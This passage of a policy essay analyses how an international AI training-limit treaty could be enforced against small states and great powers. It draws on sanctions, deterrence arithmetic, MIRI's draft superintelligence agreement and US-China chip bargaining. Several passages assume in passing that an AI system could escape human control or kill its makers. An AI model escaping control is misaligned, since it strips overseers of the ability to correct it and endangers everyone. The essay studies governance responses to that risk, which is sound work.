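Great powers sometimes satisfy a ruling when little is at stake. Russian forces seized the Greenpeace ship *Arctic Sunrise* in 2013, and Russia boycotted the case that the Netherlands brought over it. Yet Russia released the crew and the ship, and in 2019 it paid €2.7 million to settle the claim. Frontier AI matters far more to the United States and China than the ship did to Russia. A tribunal could still be useful in an AI treaty for establishing whether a breach took place, since some governments would want to know that before joining sanctions.

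### What nuclear weapons rule out

Nuclear weapons discourage any attack that might escalate, including attacks that the victim would probably not answer with a nuclear strike. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and its allies supplied Ukraine with weapons and intelligence but refused to send troops or enforce a no-fly zone. President Biden said that a direct clash between NATO and Russia would be World War III. Nuclear weapons do not prevent every such attack, however. In June 2025, Ukrainian drones destroyed or damaged some of Russia's nuclear-capable bombers, and Russia responded only with conventional weapons.

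If one nuclear power openly bombed another's data centre, the danger would be much greater than if it helped a third country. Suppose the strike carried a 2% risk of a nuclear war that would kill 100 million people. The expected death toll would be two million, and no government could justify that to punish an ordinary treaty violation. But if a government believed the training run had a 1% chance of killing everyone on Earth, it would weigh those two million expected deaths against 80 million. Whether force against a great power could ever make sense therefore depends mostly on how dangerous governments think the forbidden system is and whether a strike would stop it. If the other side had a second cluster of chips, the attacker might risk war and delay the training by only a few weeks.

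Such a threat deters only if the target also believes that foreign leaders see the danger that way. Governments racing to build the same technology would struggle to convince it of that.

### Sanctions on Russia

The sanctions on Russia after its 2022 invasion of Ukraine are the best recent test of economic pressure on a great power. The United States, the European Union and their allies froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, cut major Russian banks off from the SWIFT payment messaging system, and banned sales of advanced chips to Russia. The EU later stopped most imports of Russian oil.

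In April 2022 the International Monetary Fund expected Russia's economy to shrink by 8.5% that year. It shrank by a little over 1%, then grew by roughly 4% in each of the next two years as the government spent heavily on the war. But the US Treasury estimated at the end of 2023 that the economy was more than 5% smaller than forecasters had expected before the invasion. The central bank kept its interest rate at 21% for seven months from October 2024 to contain inflation. In 2025 growth fell to about 1%, and the government's oil and gas revenue fell by around a quarter.

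None of this made Russia withdraw. On the fourth anniversary of the invasion, the General Assembly was still passing resolutions supporting a lasting peace, and an American diplomat accused China in the Security Council of enabling Russia (The National, 2026).

The damage was limited partly because the sanctioning states protected themselves. Their $60 price cap on Russian oil, introduced in December 2022, was meant to reduce Russia's income while keeping its oil on the world market. The EU kept buying Russian gas, though less of it. Much of the world also never joined the sanctions. Trade between China and Russia rose from about $147 billion in 2021 to $245 billion in 2024. Western electronics kept reaching Russia through intermediaries in China, Turkey and elsewhere, and the Kyiv School of Economics found that Russia's imports of goods with battlefield uses in the first ten months of 2023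 were only 10% below their level before the sanctions.

Supporters of the sanctions reply that the measures were meant to shrink Russia's means of fighting, whether or not President Putin changed his mind. That is a fair defence in a war that lasts years, but a forbidden training run might be over in months. The chip ban is the sanction most relevant to AI, and it would work better on AI accelerators, which buyers need by the thousand, than on the cheap components that go into missiles.

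China would be much harder to sanction than Russia. Its economy is more than eight times as large, and its restrictions on rare earth exports have already shown that it can retaliate. In *Sanctioning China in a Taiwan Crisis* (2023), the Atlantic Council and the Rhodium Group estimated that the most severe sanctions would put at least $3 trillion of trade and financial flows at immediate risk. The United States would be harder still to sanction, because financial sanctions on other countries depend on the dollar and the American banking system.

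### When other states would act

In the deterrence model, a state complies when its expected loss from a violation, p × q × L, exceeds its gain, G. Suppose that a forbidden system is worth 10 to the state (G), inspectors have an 80% chance of detecting the training run (p), and a full response would inflict a loss of 40 (L). If others are 90% likely to act (q), the expected loss is 28.8 and the state complies. If they are only 10% likely to act, the expected loss is 3.2 and the state goes ahead. Perfect detection would raise the expected loss only to 4. Threatening a bigger punishment could work, but the loss it inflicts would have to exceed 125, more than three times the original. Raising q to about a third would be enough on its own.

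Other states decide whether to act by a calculation of their own. They will do so if

$$s \times V > K + H$$

where V is what stopping the breach is worth to them, s the chance that their measures succeed, K the direct cost of those measures, and H the harm they expect from retaliation. The following numbers are invented, but the differences run in the direction that the cases suggest.

| | Small state | Great power |
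|---|---|---|
| Value of stopping the breach (V) | 20 | 20 |
| Chance that the measures succeed (s) | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Expected benefit (s × V) | 16 | 6 |
| Direct cost (K) | 2 | 10 |
| Expected harm from retaliation (H) | 0.5 | 15 |
| Net result for the coalition | +13.5 | −19 |

The coalition acts only against the small state, even though the breach is equally dangerous in both columns. It would act against the great power if stopping the breach were worth more than about 83, roughly four times the value assumed here. Governments that feared for their countries' survival might well value it that highly. They would also have to resist leaving the sanctions to others, because every state benefits when a dangerous project stops, but only those that impose sanctions lose trade and face retaliation.

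The Russian case complicates the claim that the asymmetry lies mainly in q, the chance that others act. Western governments imposed sanctions quickly, so q was high for sanctions, but it was close to zero for direct military intervention. Russia went on fighting because the measures others were willing to take did not hurt enough to outweigh what Putin wanted from the war. A great power's size lowers L as well as q, and the two are connected because the measures that other states take most readily are those that harm themselves least, and these often do the least damage to the target. For the harshest measures, which are the only ones likely to stop a training run in time, q is still the main difference between a great power and a small state.

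### Why great powers keep most treaties

Great powers keep most of their treaties even though they have little punishment to fear, so fear of punishment can't be their only reason to comply. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles within four years, though neither could have forced the other to do it.

In *The New Sovereignty* (1995), Abram Chayes, who was one of Nicaragua's lawyers in the 1986 case, and Antonia Handler Chayes gave three reasons why states usually keep treaties. States negotiate treaties that suit them, they find it wasteful to recalculate their interests every time a rule applies, and their officials generally feel that they ought to keep agreements. The book's "managerial" view is that most violations come from vague wording, lack of capacity or slow adjustment, and few are deliberate cheating.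 It considers sanctions costly, rarely used and often ineffective, and recommends that treaty bodies focus on openness, technical help, settling disputes and steady persuasion.

Two cases fit this view fairly well. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The United States complained for six years and made clear that the radar stood in the way of further arms control. In 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. In 2018 scientists reported that someone was again producing CFC-11, an ozone-destroying gas banned under the Montreal Protocol, and other researchers traced much of the new emissions to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers without any state having imposed sanctions, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen sharply.

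But an illegal ingredient for insulating foam was worth very little to the Chinese state. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom raised roughly this objection in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996). They measured a treaty's depth by how much it changes what states would otherwise have done. Many treaties have good compliance records because they are shallow, and governments avoid deep treaties that they can't enforce. The deeper a treaty is, the more a state gains by cheating, and the heavier the punishment it must expect if the treaty is to hold.

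The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 supports this argument. It banned a class of weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union helped to draft it, then secretly expanded a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people and ran until the early 1990s. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union fits the argument less well because it demanded a lot of both sides, although it came with unusually thorough inspections and each side could resume building if the other cheated. It collapsed in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of deploying a banned missile.

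A shallow AI limit, such as a ceiling above anything that companies plan to train, would not restrict them, and great powers would probably keep it. The strictest proposed ceiling, 10^24 FLOP, is very deep because it would forbid systems weaker than ones that companies in both countries have already built. With the numbers used above, a great power facing an expected loss of 3.2 would obey a limit if compliance meant losing 2, but not if it meant losing 10. Chatham House holds that the United States has no incentive to accept international limits when it can regulate its own companies, which is what Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would predict for a deep treaty.

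The managerial view is more plausible if both governments come to fear the technology itself. A leader who thought a forbidden system might escape control would see much less to gain from building one, and might want to cheat mainly because they worried that the other side already was. Reliable evidence that the other side was complying would then matter more than punishment. But at present many people in both countries think that whoever builds the most capable AI first will gain a lasting advantage, and for a government that believes this, G is enormous.

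### Reputation as a restraint

A state that breaks a treaty may find it harder to make agreements afterwards. Unlike sanctions, this loss doesn't depend on anyone else's willingness to pay for a punishment, because other governments only have to trust the state less. If R is the value of the trust that a state would lose on being caught, it complies when

$$p \times (q \times L + R) > G$$

With the great power's earlier numbers and an R of 8, the expected loss is 9.6, slightly less than the gain of 10. Perfect detection would raise the expected loss to 12, and the state would comply. Verification is therefore worth more against a great power than it is in the model without reputation, even if nobody is prepared to impose sanctions.

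Finke expects this restraint to matter most to great powers, and some evidence suggests that they do care how they look. China has often abstained when Russia cast a veto alone, and Security Council Report notes that China cast all 15 of its vetoes between 2007 and 2025 jointly with Russia. But this record does not show that China would hesitate to cast a lone veto against a resolution aimed at its own AI programme.

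A state's reputation also varies by subject. Downs and Michael Jones argued in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law* (2002) that states have several reputations, so a government that breaks an environmental treaty may still be a trusted trading partner. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 while Iran was complying, and other governments kept signing agreements with it, though sometimes more warily. Breaking an AI limit would do the most damage to a state's standing in later AI negotiations, and a government that had just decided it was better off without limits might not care much about that.

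The value of a good reputation also depends on how much a state will need others in future. Finke thinks reputation would matter most if states with advanced AI still gained from trading with states that lacked it, but is unsure whether they would. A government that expected its new systems to make it rich and secure without foreign partners would have little reason to care whether other states trusted it. A lead of a few months would not make a state that independent, so a government that gained one by cheating would still need to borrow from, sell to and negotiate with the states it had deceived.

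## A draft superintelligence treaty tested on a small violator and a large one

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) aims to prevent artificial superintelligence, which it defines as an AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. They offer the text as an illustration and call its numbers guesses. It has fifteen articles with a commentary on each, so readers can trace one breach through it clause by clause. Its procedures could stop a breach by a small member state within days, but China or the United States could block nearly all of them.

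### The Council and the technical body

The Executive Council sets policy, approves challenge inspections (short-notice visits to suspected sites) and rules on violations. It begins with the United States and China as members and can act only when both agree. Other states could join later, but MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement describes the council as consisting of those two "initially and perhaps ultimately".

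The Coalition Technical Body keeps the chip registers, coordinates inspectors and updates the technical rules. The Council appoints its Director-General, and either Council member can veto its decisions. In an emergency, the Director-General can act alone to change the training limits for thirty days, but cannot order a challenge inspection or declare a violation.

Other members can complain, suggest amendments and attend Council sessions by invitation, but they have no vote. They also don't have to pay, because the Council's members fund the regular budget.

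### A hidden cluster in a small member state

Suppose a small member state keeps 1,000 H100s in an undeclared warehouse. That is more than sixty times the number it may hold outside a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues estimate that such a cluster would reach the 10^24 FLOP ceiling in just under twelve days. They assume lower-precision arithmetic, which doubles the rate used earlier. American intelligence discovers the warehouse on the day the training run starts.

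Under Article XI, Washington notifies the government, the Council and the Director-General. The government has 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to explain itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for a similar reply, but the draft treaty sets a shorter deadline because AI moves quickly. The run would still be more than two-fifths complete by the fifth day. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would finish it in about 28 hours, before the acknowledgement was due.

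Washington can save time by requesting a challenge inspection at once under Article X. The Council would probably agree, since neither power wants a third country to build a system that both have agreed not to build. The accused state must then open the warehouse within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials from other members may watch the site and search any person or vehicle leaving it, which makes it harder to drive the chips away. The accused state and the requesting state must both approve the inspectors, but the technical body keeps lists of acceptable people, which should prevent long arguments.

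If the inspectors find the cluster, the Council can declare a violation and order the state to give up its AI hardware. It can also call for sanctions or recommend force. Article II makes the case easier to prove, because any unauthorised training above the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the government says it was for.

If the state still refuses, Article XII lets any member take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks, seizure of chips and air strikes, on credible evidence of such an attempt. Sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council should come first except in an emergency, which would surely include a training run a few days from completion. The attacker must publish its reasons, limit harm to civilians and stop when the threat is over, and it may not annex territory or overthrow the government. All members, including the target, promise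 not to retaliate. The Council then reviews whether the attack was necessary and proportionate.

If both powers agreed, the small state could lose its chips within a week of the first notice. It could complain to the Council that the attacker had abused Article XII, but the attacker would quite likely be a Council member. An attack must end once the coalition certifies that the forbidden work has stopped, but a Council member could presumably veto that certificate while its own attack was under way.

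A small state with a friend on the Council would be much safer. If China wanted to protect that state, it could block the inspection and the finding of violation, just as it could for a warehouse of its own.

### The same cluster in China

In the second test, the warehouse is in western China. The United States sends its notice, and China replies on the fifth day that the building houses computers for a hospital. Article XI sets no penalty for a false answer. The United States then requests a challenge inspection, which needs the consent of both Council members, and China refuses.

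The procedure can go no further without China's agreement. Only the Council can declare a violation, order a member to surrender chips, call for sanctions or recommend force. The general consensus rule applies to "proactive" decisions, a word the draft does not define, and an American lawyer might argue that a finding of violation is not proactive. China's vote would still be needed, because a majority on a two-member Council requires both members. The Council also can't be the "neutral arbitrator" MIRI says it could be in disputes when one of its members is the defendant.

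No article requires an accused Council member to abstain, even to the limited extent that the UN Charter does. Adding such a rule to MIRI's draft would not be enough. If China had to abstain, the United States alone would decide whether to inspect Chinese sites, up to the draft's limit of twenty inspections a year, so China would not sign. The Council would need other members to judge the case. The draft allows the Council to expand but keeps the consensus rule, so each new member could veto action against itself and its allies.

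The accused power would also see much of the evidence. Article X requires the technical body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to both powers. It also requires the protection of whistleblowers' identities, but the body would probably struggle to follow both rules if a Chinese engineer reported the warehouse. The engineer would be safer going directly to the American government, which the article allows. American intelligence agencies would also have good reason to keep their best evidence from the technical body.

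The United States could still act under Article XII without anyone's permission. It could impose sanctions, sabotage the cluster or bomb it, and the Council could not condemn the attack without the United States' vote. If Japan carried out the sabotage instead, the United States could protect Japan from punishment. The agreement therefore leaves China free to obstruct the inspection and the United States free to attack. The earlier points about nuclear weapons and trade apply to what would happen next. Scher and colleagues cite the sanctions, sabotage and air strikes against Iran and the 1998 bombing of Iraq as precedents for Article XII, but neither country had nuclear weapons.

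All of this works the same way if the warehouse is in Nevada and China makes the accusation.

### Other powers reserved for Washington and Beijing

Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site. This rule would apply to French and Californian universities alike, so the United States and China could each block the other's medium-sized projects, but France could not block any country's. American and Chinese officials would also interview AI researchers in other countries and place auditors inside high-risk organisations.

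The Council would also control much of the chip industry. A Dutch company could sell chip-making machines to another member only if both powers approved, and the Council could cap the world's production of AI chips. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan declare itself bound by the agreement and accept inspections, as it does with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Council, whose decisions Beijing could veto, would then supervise Taiwan's chip plants.

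Article VII lets the technical body limit foreign inspectors' access to sensitive sites, such as military and intelligence data centres, and rely more on automated monitoring there. The great powers own most of the large sites of this kind. The authors acknowledge that this lighter treatment could weaken the agreement if members thought it unfair. Article VII also allows for remote off-switches on chips. The Council would control these switches, so they would be useless against a Council member unless each power could switch off the other's chips. The authors mention that option but leave it out of the treaty text.

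Amendments under Article XIV take effect as soon as the Council agrees on them. Other members can submit suggestions, but the Council may ignore them. The two powers could therefore rewrite the agreement after everyone else had joined. A state that disliked the new terms would have to give twelve months' notice under Article XV and, during that time, destroy its large clusters and chip-making machines or move them to a place the Council approves. If it later tried to build superintelligence, any member could still attack it.

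If China gave notice of withdrawal, it would have to dismantle or hand over most of its AI industry, including its chip factories. The draft doesn't suspend a departing country's Council seat during the notice period, so China could veto the arrangements for its own departure. Other countries could force it to give up the chips only by the same dangerous means as before.

### The authors' defence of the design

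Scher and colleagues argue that the voting rules reflect who has to agree. They estimate that an American pause might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries, with no enforcement elsewhere, might last a couple of years before the next country did. No agreement can work without the two leaders, and the fewer states that have to approve a change, the faster the rules can adapt to the technology. This is a good argument for giving both powers a veto over the limits, but a much less convincing one for letting each block an investigation of its own conduct. Both countries have joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it.

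Scher and colleagues do not expect members to trust each other blindly. The United States and China would each use their own intelligence services to look for cheating, and all members would promise not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide anything from them. This would probably catch a large secret project. Satellites are little help with smaller sites, so investigators would have to rely on sales records, informants and inspections. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) worries that both governments might quietly set aside some chips before monitoring begins and give them to secret projects run by their best scientists.

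For the Chinese warehouse, independent verification might well convince Washington that China was cheating, but other governments would be harder to convince. If China had blocked the inspection, the accusation would rest on American intelligence, and many governments remember the false claims about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 invasion. Independent verification therefore raises the chance that a rival detects the breach (p in the earlier model) much more than the chance that other states act on it (q). Without an official finding, the violator's reputation (R) would probably suffer less too.

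If the Council is deadlocked, Scher and colleagues would have states rely on self-defence. They say that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it considers necessary for its own security, and that openly stating when force is acceptable strengthens deterrence and makes abuse less likely. That is plausible for a small state, which would know in advance what it was risking. But the United States is deterred from bombing a Chinese data centre mainly by fear of retaliation, and it could put little trust in China's promise not to retaliate, since China would already have broken the agreement in secret.

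MIRI more or less concedes this in a post on states that stay outside the agreement. If one state rushes to build superintelligence, others will probably try to sabotage the effort. But if they have their own chips and aren't sure they can stop it, they may abandon the agreement and join the race. The United States and China fit this second case better than any other pair of countries.

The authors' most important argument is that leaders who understood the danger would not want to cheat. Scher argues that nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage, whereas a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, including its makers. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement to wartime alliances between rivals, such as Britain and the United States with the Soviet Union against Germany, or China's Nationalists with its Communists against Japan. If both governments kept believing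 in the threat, they would hardly need to enforce the agreement against each other.

MIRI thinks it plausible that only one of the two powers is fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone, while the other merely has enough doubt to hesitate. It also thinks that deterrence will fail against people who believe they can win the race, and that the coalition therefore has to make building superintelligence impossible. The draft gives the two powers the means to prevent a small state from building it, but gives the more convinced power no safe way to prevent the other from doing so.

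The wartime alliances also give some reason for doubt. The United States and Britain hid their atomic bomb project from their Soviet ally, whose spies stole the designs anyway. The Chinese Nationalists attacked an army of their Communist allies in 1941, more than four years before Japan surrendered. Those alliances lasted only a few years, whereas Scher and colleagues want an agreement that could last for decades. A twenty-year halt would have to survive five American presidential elections, and one president or Chinese leader who thought the danger exaggerated could end it.

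### A larger council in the earlier draft

MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published online as a companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same training limits and nearly the same rules on force and withdrawal. But it gives power to a much wider group of states, which would act through a new international agency.

| | Earlier draft | November 2025 agreement |
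|---|---|---|
| Members of the Council | The UN Security Council's five permanent members and ten elected states | The United States and China, at first |
| Challenge inspection | Majority of the Council | Both Council members |
| Finding of violation | Majority of the Council | Both Council members |
| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | The agency reviews it; no reply within 30 days counts as approval | American and Chinese inspectors approve it in writing |
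| Amendments | Any member state can block them | Both Council members |
| Regular budget | All members pay, on a scale based on UN dues | Council members pay |

Under the earlier draft, China could vote on the inspection of its warehouse, but it would have only one vote in fifteen, and eight other members could outvote it. China could try to prevent a vote by boycotting the meeting, but the quorum is ten, so five other members would also have to stay away. If the vote passed, the Council could demand entry to the warehouse and, if China refused, declare that China had broken the treaty.

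China could still keep the gates shut, and the Council could no more force them open than the United States could alone. But an official finding by the fifteen-member Council would hurt China's reputation more than an American accusation would, and other governments could use it to justify sanctions. The earlier draft would therefore give a great power more reason not to cheat, though perhaps not enough if that power expected a decisive advantage from the system it was building.

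The larger council has two serious drawbacks. Any member state, however small, could block an amendment, although the Council could still update the technical limits by majority vote. Each great power would also have to let a group of mostly other states decide whether to inspect its most secret sites. The Trump administration would almost certainly refuse, and so might its successors. Washington and Beijing would find the two-member Council easier to accept, largely because neither could lose a vote in it.

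## Answering a breach by withdrawing cooperation, trade or chips

When two states of similar strength make a treaty, each is protected mainly by its freedom to stop complying if the other stops, which requires no court, council or ally. Governments use this remedy routinely in trade, where a country that faces an illegal tariff can raise one of its own. The remedy works much less well for an AI limit, because the injured side would respond to a forbidden training run by starting another.

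### Suspension for material breach

Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) sets out when a state may suspend or end a treaty in response to a material breach, which is an unjustified repudiation of the treaty or a violation of a provision essential to its purpose. In a two-party treaty, the other party may suspend or end the treaty, in whole or in part. In a treaty with many members, the others may do the same by unanimous agreement, and a state that the breach particularly affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. If a treaty depends so heavily on everyone's compliance that one serious breach changes the position of every party, as disarmament treaties do, any innocent member may suspend its own obligations altogether.

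A strict AI limit would probably fall into this last group. If China trained a forbidden system, the United States could lawfully suspend its own ceiling, and so could India, France and everyone else. The Convention normally requires three months' notice, but makes an exception for special urgency, which would surely cover a training run that was about to finish. (The United States never ratified the Convention, though it accepts many of its rules as customary law.)

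The end of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty shows how this remedy can go wrong. The treaty banned American and Russian ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In July 2014 the Obama administration announced that Russia had tested a banned cruise missile. The finding rested on American intelligence because on-site inspections had ended in 2001. Russia denied it and accused the United States of violations. For more than four years the United States kept to the treaty while it tried diplomacy, sanctions on two Russian companies, and research the treaty allowed on a missile of its own, but Russia still deployed its missile.

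In February 2019 the Trump administration suspended US obligations under the INF Treaty and gave six months' notice of withdrawal. Russia suspended its own obligations at once, and the treaty ended on 2 August, so the remedy removed the limit it was meant to protect. Sixteen days later the United States tested a missile that the treaty would have banned. Russia kept the missiles it had built, and in November 2024 it fired a new intermediate-range missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro.

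The threat to end the treaty was also weak from the start, because Russia had its own reasons to want the treaty gone. President Putin had complained since 2007 that it barred Russia from having missiles that its neighbours were building, and the Trump administration had the same complaint about China.

The United States gained something by leaving, since its new missiles could help deter Russia's. But if the danger is that an AI system escapes human control, a second such system would not protect anyone from the first.

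### When the threat of suspension is enough

Reciprocity can still deter a state that wants the treaty to last. Suppose that a breach would end the deal for good. The state would gain g once, before the other side responded. In every later period it would lose c, the value of the deal, and suffer h, the harm from a renewed race. It would also have a chance w of a lasting lead worth W per period. It complies if

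$$\frac{\delta\,(c + h - wW)}{1 - \delta} \ge g$$

where δ is its patience, the weight it gives to the next period compared with this one. Dividing by 1 − δ adds up all the later periods.

If each period is a year, g is 5, c is 1, and a race would bring neither harm nor any chance of a lasting lead, then δ must be at least 0.83. This means the state must value a benefit next year at 83% or more of the same benefit now. δ also depends on political risk. If there is a one-in-five chance each year that the other government will abandon the deal anyway, δ can't exceed 0.8, and the threat fails however patient the leader is.

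A breach is much harder to deter by withdrawing cooperation if it could win the state a lasting lead. A one-in-ten chance of a lead worth 10 a year is worth 1 a year on average, which cancels the whole value of a deal worth 1 a year. However much the state values the future, the threat of losing the deal then won't deter it unless the race itself does harm.

| What the leader believes | h | wW | Patience needed (δ) |
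|---|---|---|---|
| A race is harmless and gives no lasting lead | 0 | 0 | 0.83 |
| A race is harmless and might give a lasting lead | 0 | 1 | No value is enough |
| A race is dangerous but might give a lasting lead | 4 | 1 | 0.56 |
| A race is dangerous and nobody would control the result | 4 | 0 | 0.50 |

Reciprocity deters leaders who fear AI but may do nothing to deter leaders who mainly want to win. Fear also weakens a leader's own threats. A president who thinks an AI race could kill everyone will be reluctant to punish China by joining one, and Beijing may guess this. If only one of the two governments is afraid, that government is easy to deter and has trouble deterring the other.

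Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works out when the injured country would gain by resuming development. In the paper's main example, the risk of catastrophe is 20% if one country races and 40% if both do. The injured country restarts because it values the power it would recover at 1.2 and the extra cost and risk at 0.8. If the risk with two racers were above about 53%, and nothing else in the example changed, it would do better to wait, and its threat to restart would not be credible. The choice depends on how much danger the second racer adds. A leader who thought that one reckless project was already nearly as deadly as two might well restart.

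A lighter punishment would be safer but deter less. In the simplest case in the table, a state with a δ of 0.95 would breach if it expected a five-year suspension and comply if it expected six. A six-year suspension would allow six years of unrestricted training, which the treaty exists to prevent altogether.

Faster detection helps more. If the other side responded within a month instead of a year, and the one-off gain shrank in proportion, the same state would comply even if it valued next year at only 11% of this one. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) similarly treats the most stable agreement as the one that least improves the first defector's odds of winning the race. Members of an agreement that relies on verification could defect suddenly, but if monitoring were almost continuous, they might have only hours to do something decisive.

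### How the time to respond shrinks

Gan's main argument is that the time available to respond shrinks during a pause. In the model, one side leads the other by six months. Both stop advancing and pay for monitoring, but either may secretly resume. If the other side finds out in time, it resumes too, and the cheater gets an ordinary race instead of a head start.

At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch the frozen leader. But both countries keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months in the model, so a secret programme that starts later runs faster. After a year of honest compliance the follower could catch up in 8.6 months, and after two years in 5.7, even though the visible gap between the two countries would not have changed.

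A shorter window requires more monitoring, which eventually costs more than the agreement is worth. In the main example, this happens when the window falls below 6.9 months, so cooperation can last until month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8, while doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. If both sides do matching, verified safety research, cooperation becomes more valuable and can last until month 25.5. Rivals that are more alike have less time. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months.

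These dates depend on invented national values, so the direction of the changes is more useful than the exact numbers. Gan also assumes that nobody limits the growth of computing power. The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues would let its Council cap chip production, which should delay the dates a great deal, but better algorithms would keep them from being delayed indefinitely.

Monitoring that is good enough to deter cheating can still fail to stop most attempts. In the example, monitors need only a 32% chance of catching a secret advance in time to make cheating unprofitable, but a state that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. That might be tolerable for a trade agreement, but a treaty meant to prevent human extinction would need far more monitoring than deterrence requires.

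### Throttling chips

The injured side can avoid these problems by leaving the AI limit in force and withdrawing something else. For the United States, the obvious choice is computing power.

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) want Washington to use such pressure before any treaty exists. They argue that China will not accept a deal to slow AI development if it would remain in second place for good, and that the United States must be ready to threaten throttling to get a mutual deal. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives a little experimental support to the worry about second place. Its players choose in each round between a safe step and an unsafe one that takes them 50% further, and falling behind pushes them towards the unsafe step. A laboratory game is weak evidence about how Beijing would behave, but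 a limit that froze an American lead would give China much the same incentive.

A threat to cut off chips can enforce a treaty only if the other country is still receiving them. For most of the past few years, Washington has tried to keep the best chips away from China whatever China does, and a penalty that applies either way gives a government no reason to obey a limit.

In December 2025 the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China in return for 25% of the revenue (Bauerle Danzman, 2026, *A Strategy of Extraction*). This gave Washington something to withdraw later, but Washington obtained no promise about AI in exchange. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that President Trump had won a trade truce six weeks earlier without offering chips. It also saw signs that Beijing would make Chinese customers keep using Huawei chips and buy foreign ones only to fill the gaps.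 Washington would gain little leverage by threatening to withhold chips that China was working hard to do without.

*Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), by Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds of Rhodium Group, compares the computing power installed in the United States with all that Chinese firms can use, including what they rent abroad. It estimates that if Washington let Chinese firms rent through American cloud companies, the American advantage would fall from a peak of 7 times in 2027 to between 3 and 5 times in 2030. If Washington blocked rentals and smuggling and stopped H200 sales, the advantage in 2027 would be 12 times instead of 6. By 2030 it would be between 5 and 17 times, depending mostly on how many chips China could make itself.

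The rental policy gives Washington more to threaten with, because it could cut off rented computing power at once. The strict policy leaves Washington almost nothing to withdraw, but it would slow a Chinese breakout. In Gan's model, a follower with less computing power takes longer to catch up, which gives the leader more time to respond. Neither policy restrains the United States, and China would want some assurance about American conduct before signing anything.

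If the aim is to hold China to a treaty, renting chips looks better than selling them. An exporter could also deliver chips in monthly instalments, each conditional on a clean inspection. A government could then punish a breach by withholding the next shipment, which is politically easier than announcing a new sanction. But chips last for years, so after a few years of deliveries, withholding the next instalment would hardly matter.

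### Chips against rare earths in 2025

In April 2025 China answered new American tariffs by requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Within weeks, magnet shortages interrupted car production, including at a Ford plant in Chicago. The United States restricted sales of chip-design software and jet-engine parts to China, then lifted those restrictions that summer after China agreed to speed up rare earth licences.

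A sharper second round began on 29 September, when the US Commerce Department extended its export blacklist to subsidiaries at least half owned by listed companies. Ten days later China announced much wider controls. Foreign companies would need Chinese permission to export some products containing even tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths, wherever they made them. President Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. On 30 October the two presidents met in South Korea and agreed to what TBPN Digest's *Former NSC official Chris McGuire on the US-China tech freeze* (2025) describes as a freeze for a freeze. Washington suspended the subsidiaries rule and Beijing paused its October controls.

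This worked better as reciprocity than the end of the missile treaty did. Each side hurt the other, and within about a month both had returned roughly to where they started. But both measures were public and easy to reverse, since a government can suspend an export rule with a signature. If a state had breached a limit by building an AI system, it could promise to delete the system but secretly keep a copy.

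The truce also made Washington less willing to punish other Chinese conduct. Even before the October meeting, officials told the American export-control bureau to avoid tough moves against China, according to OODA Loop's *Donald Trump freezes export controls to secure trade deal with China*. CNAS's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026) reports that the Trump administration then withheld export controls and sanctions that would have punished Chinese cyberespionage, because it feared upsetting the truce. The Commerce Department also dropped a plan to restrict Chinese drones.

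This is the closest available parallel to a breach of an AI limit. One side secretly did something harmful, the other found out, and trade dependence protected the offender from a response.

Dependence can in principle deter the breach as well, since a state that needs its rival's goods has more to lose. In the deterrence model, dependence raises L, the loss that a response would inflict, but lowers q, the chance that anyone responds. If closer trade doubles L from 10 to 20 and cuts q from 0.6 to 0.2, while the chance of detection stays at 0.8, the expected loss falls from 4.8 to 3.2 and cheating becomes more attractive. The cheat also moves first and in secret, while the other government has to start the trade war in public and explain the shortages to its voters.

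Fear of retaliation does not always stop a government from acting, though. In September 2026 the United States and China extended their truce to 10 January 2027 (Open Magazine, *US-China Extend Trade Truce*, 2026). On 9 November China extended its pause on rare earth curbs by two months (Fitzgerald, *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*, 2026). A week later Washington brought in the rule against renting advanced chips to Chinese companies through data centres in third countries. China's commerce ministry said the rule broke the consensus between the two presidents and promised countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). Two days after that, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, where they held hands and hugged briefly but did not settle the dispute over chips (Ng, *Trump,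 Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

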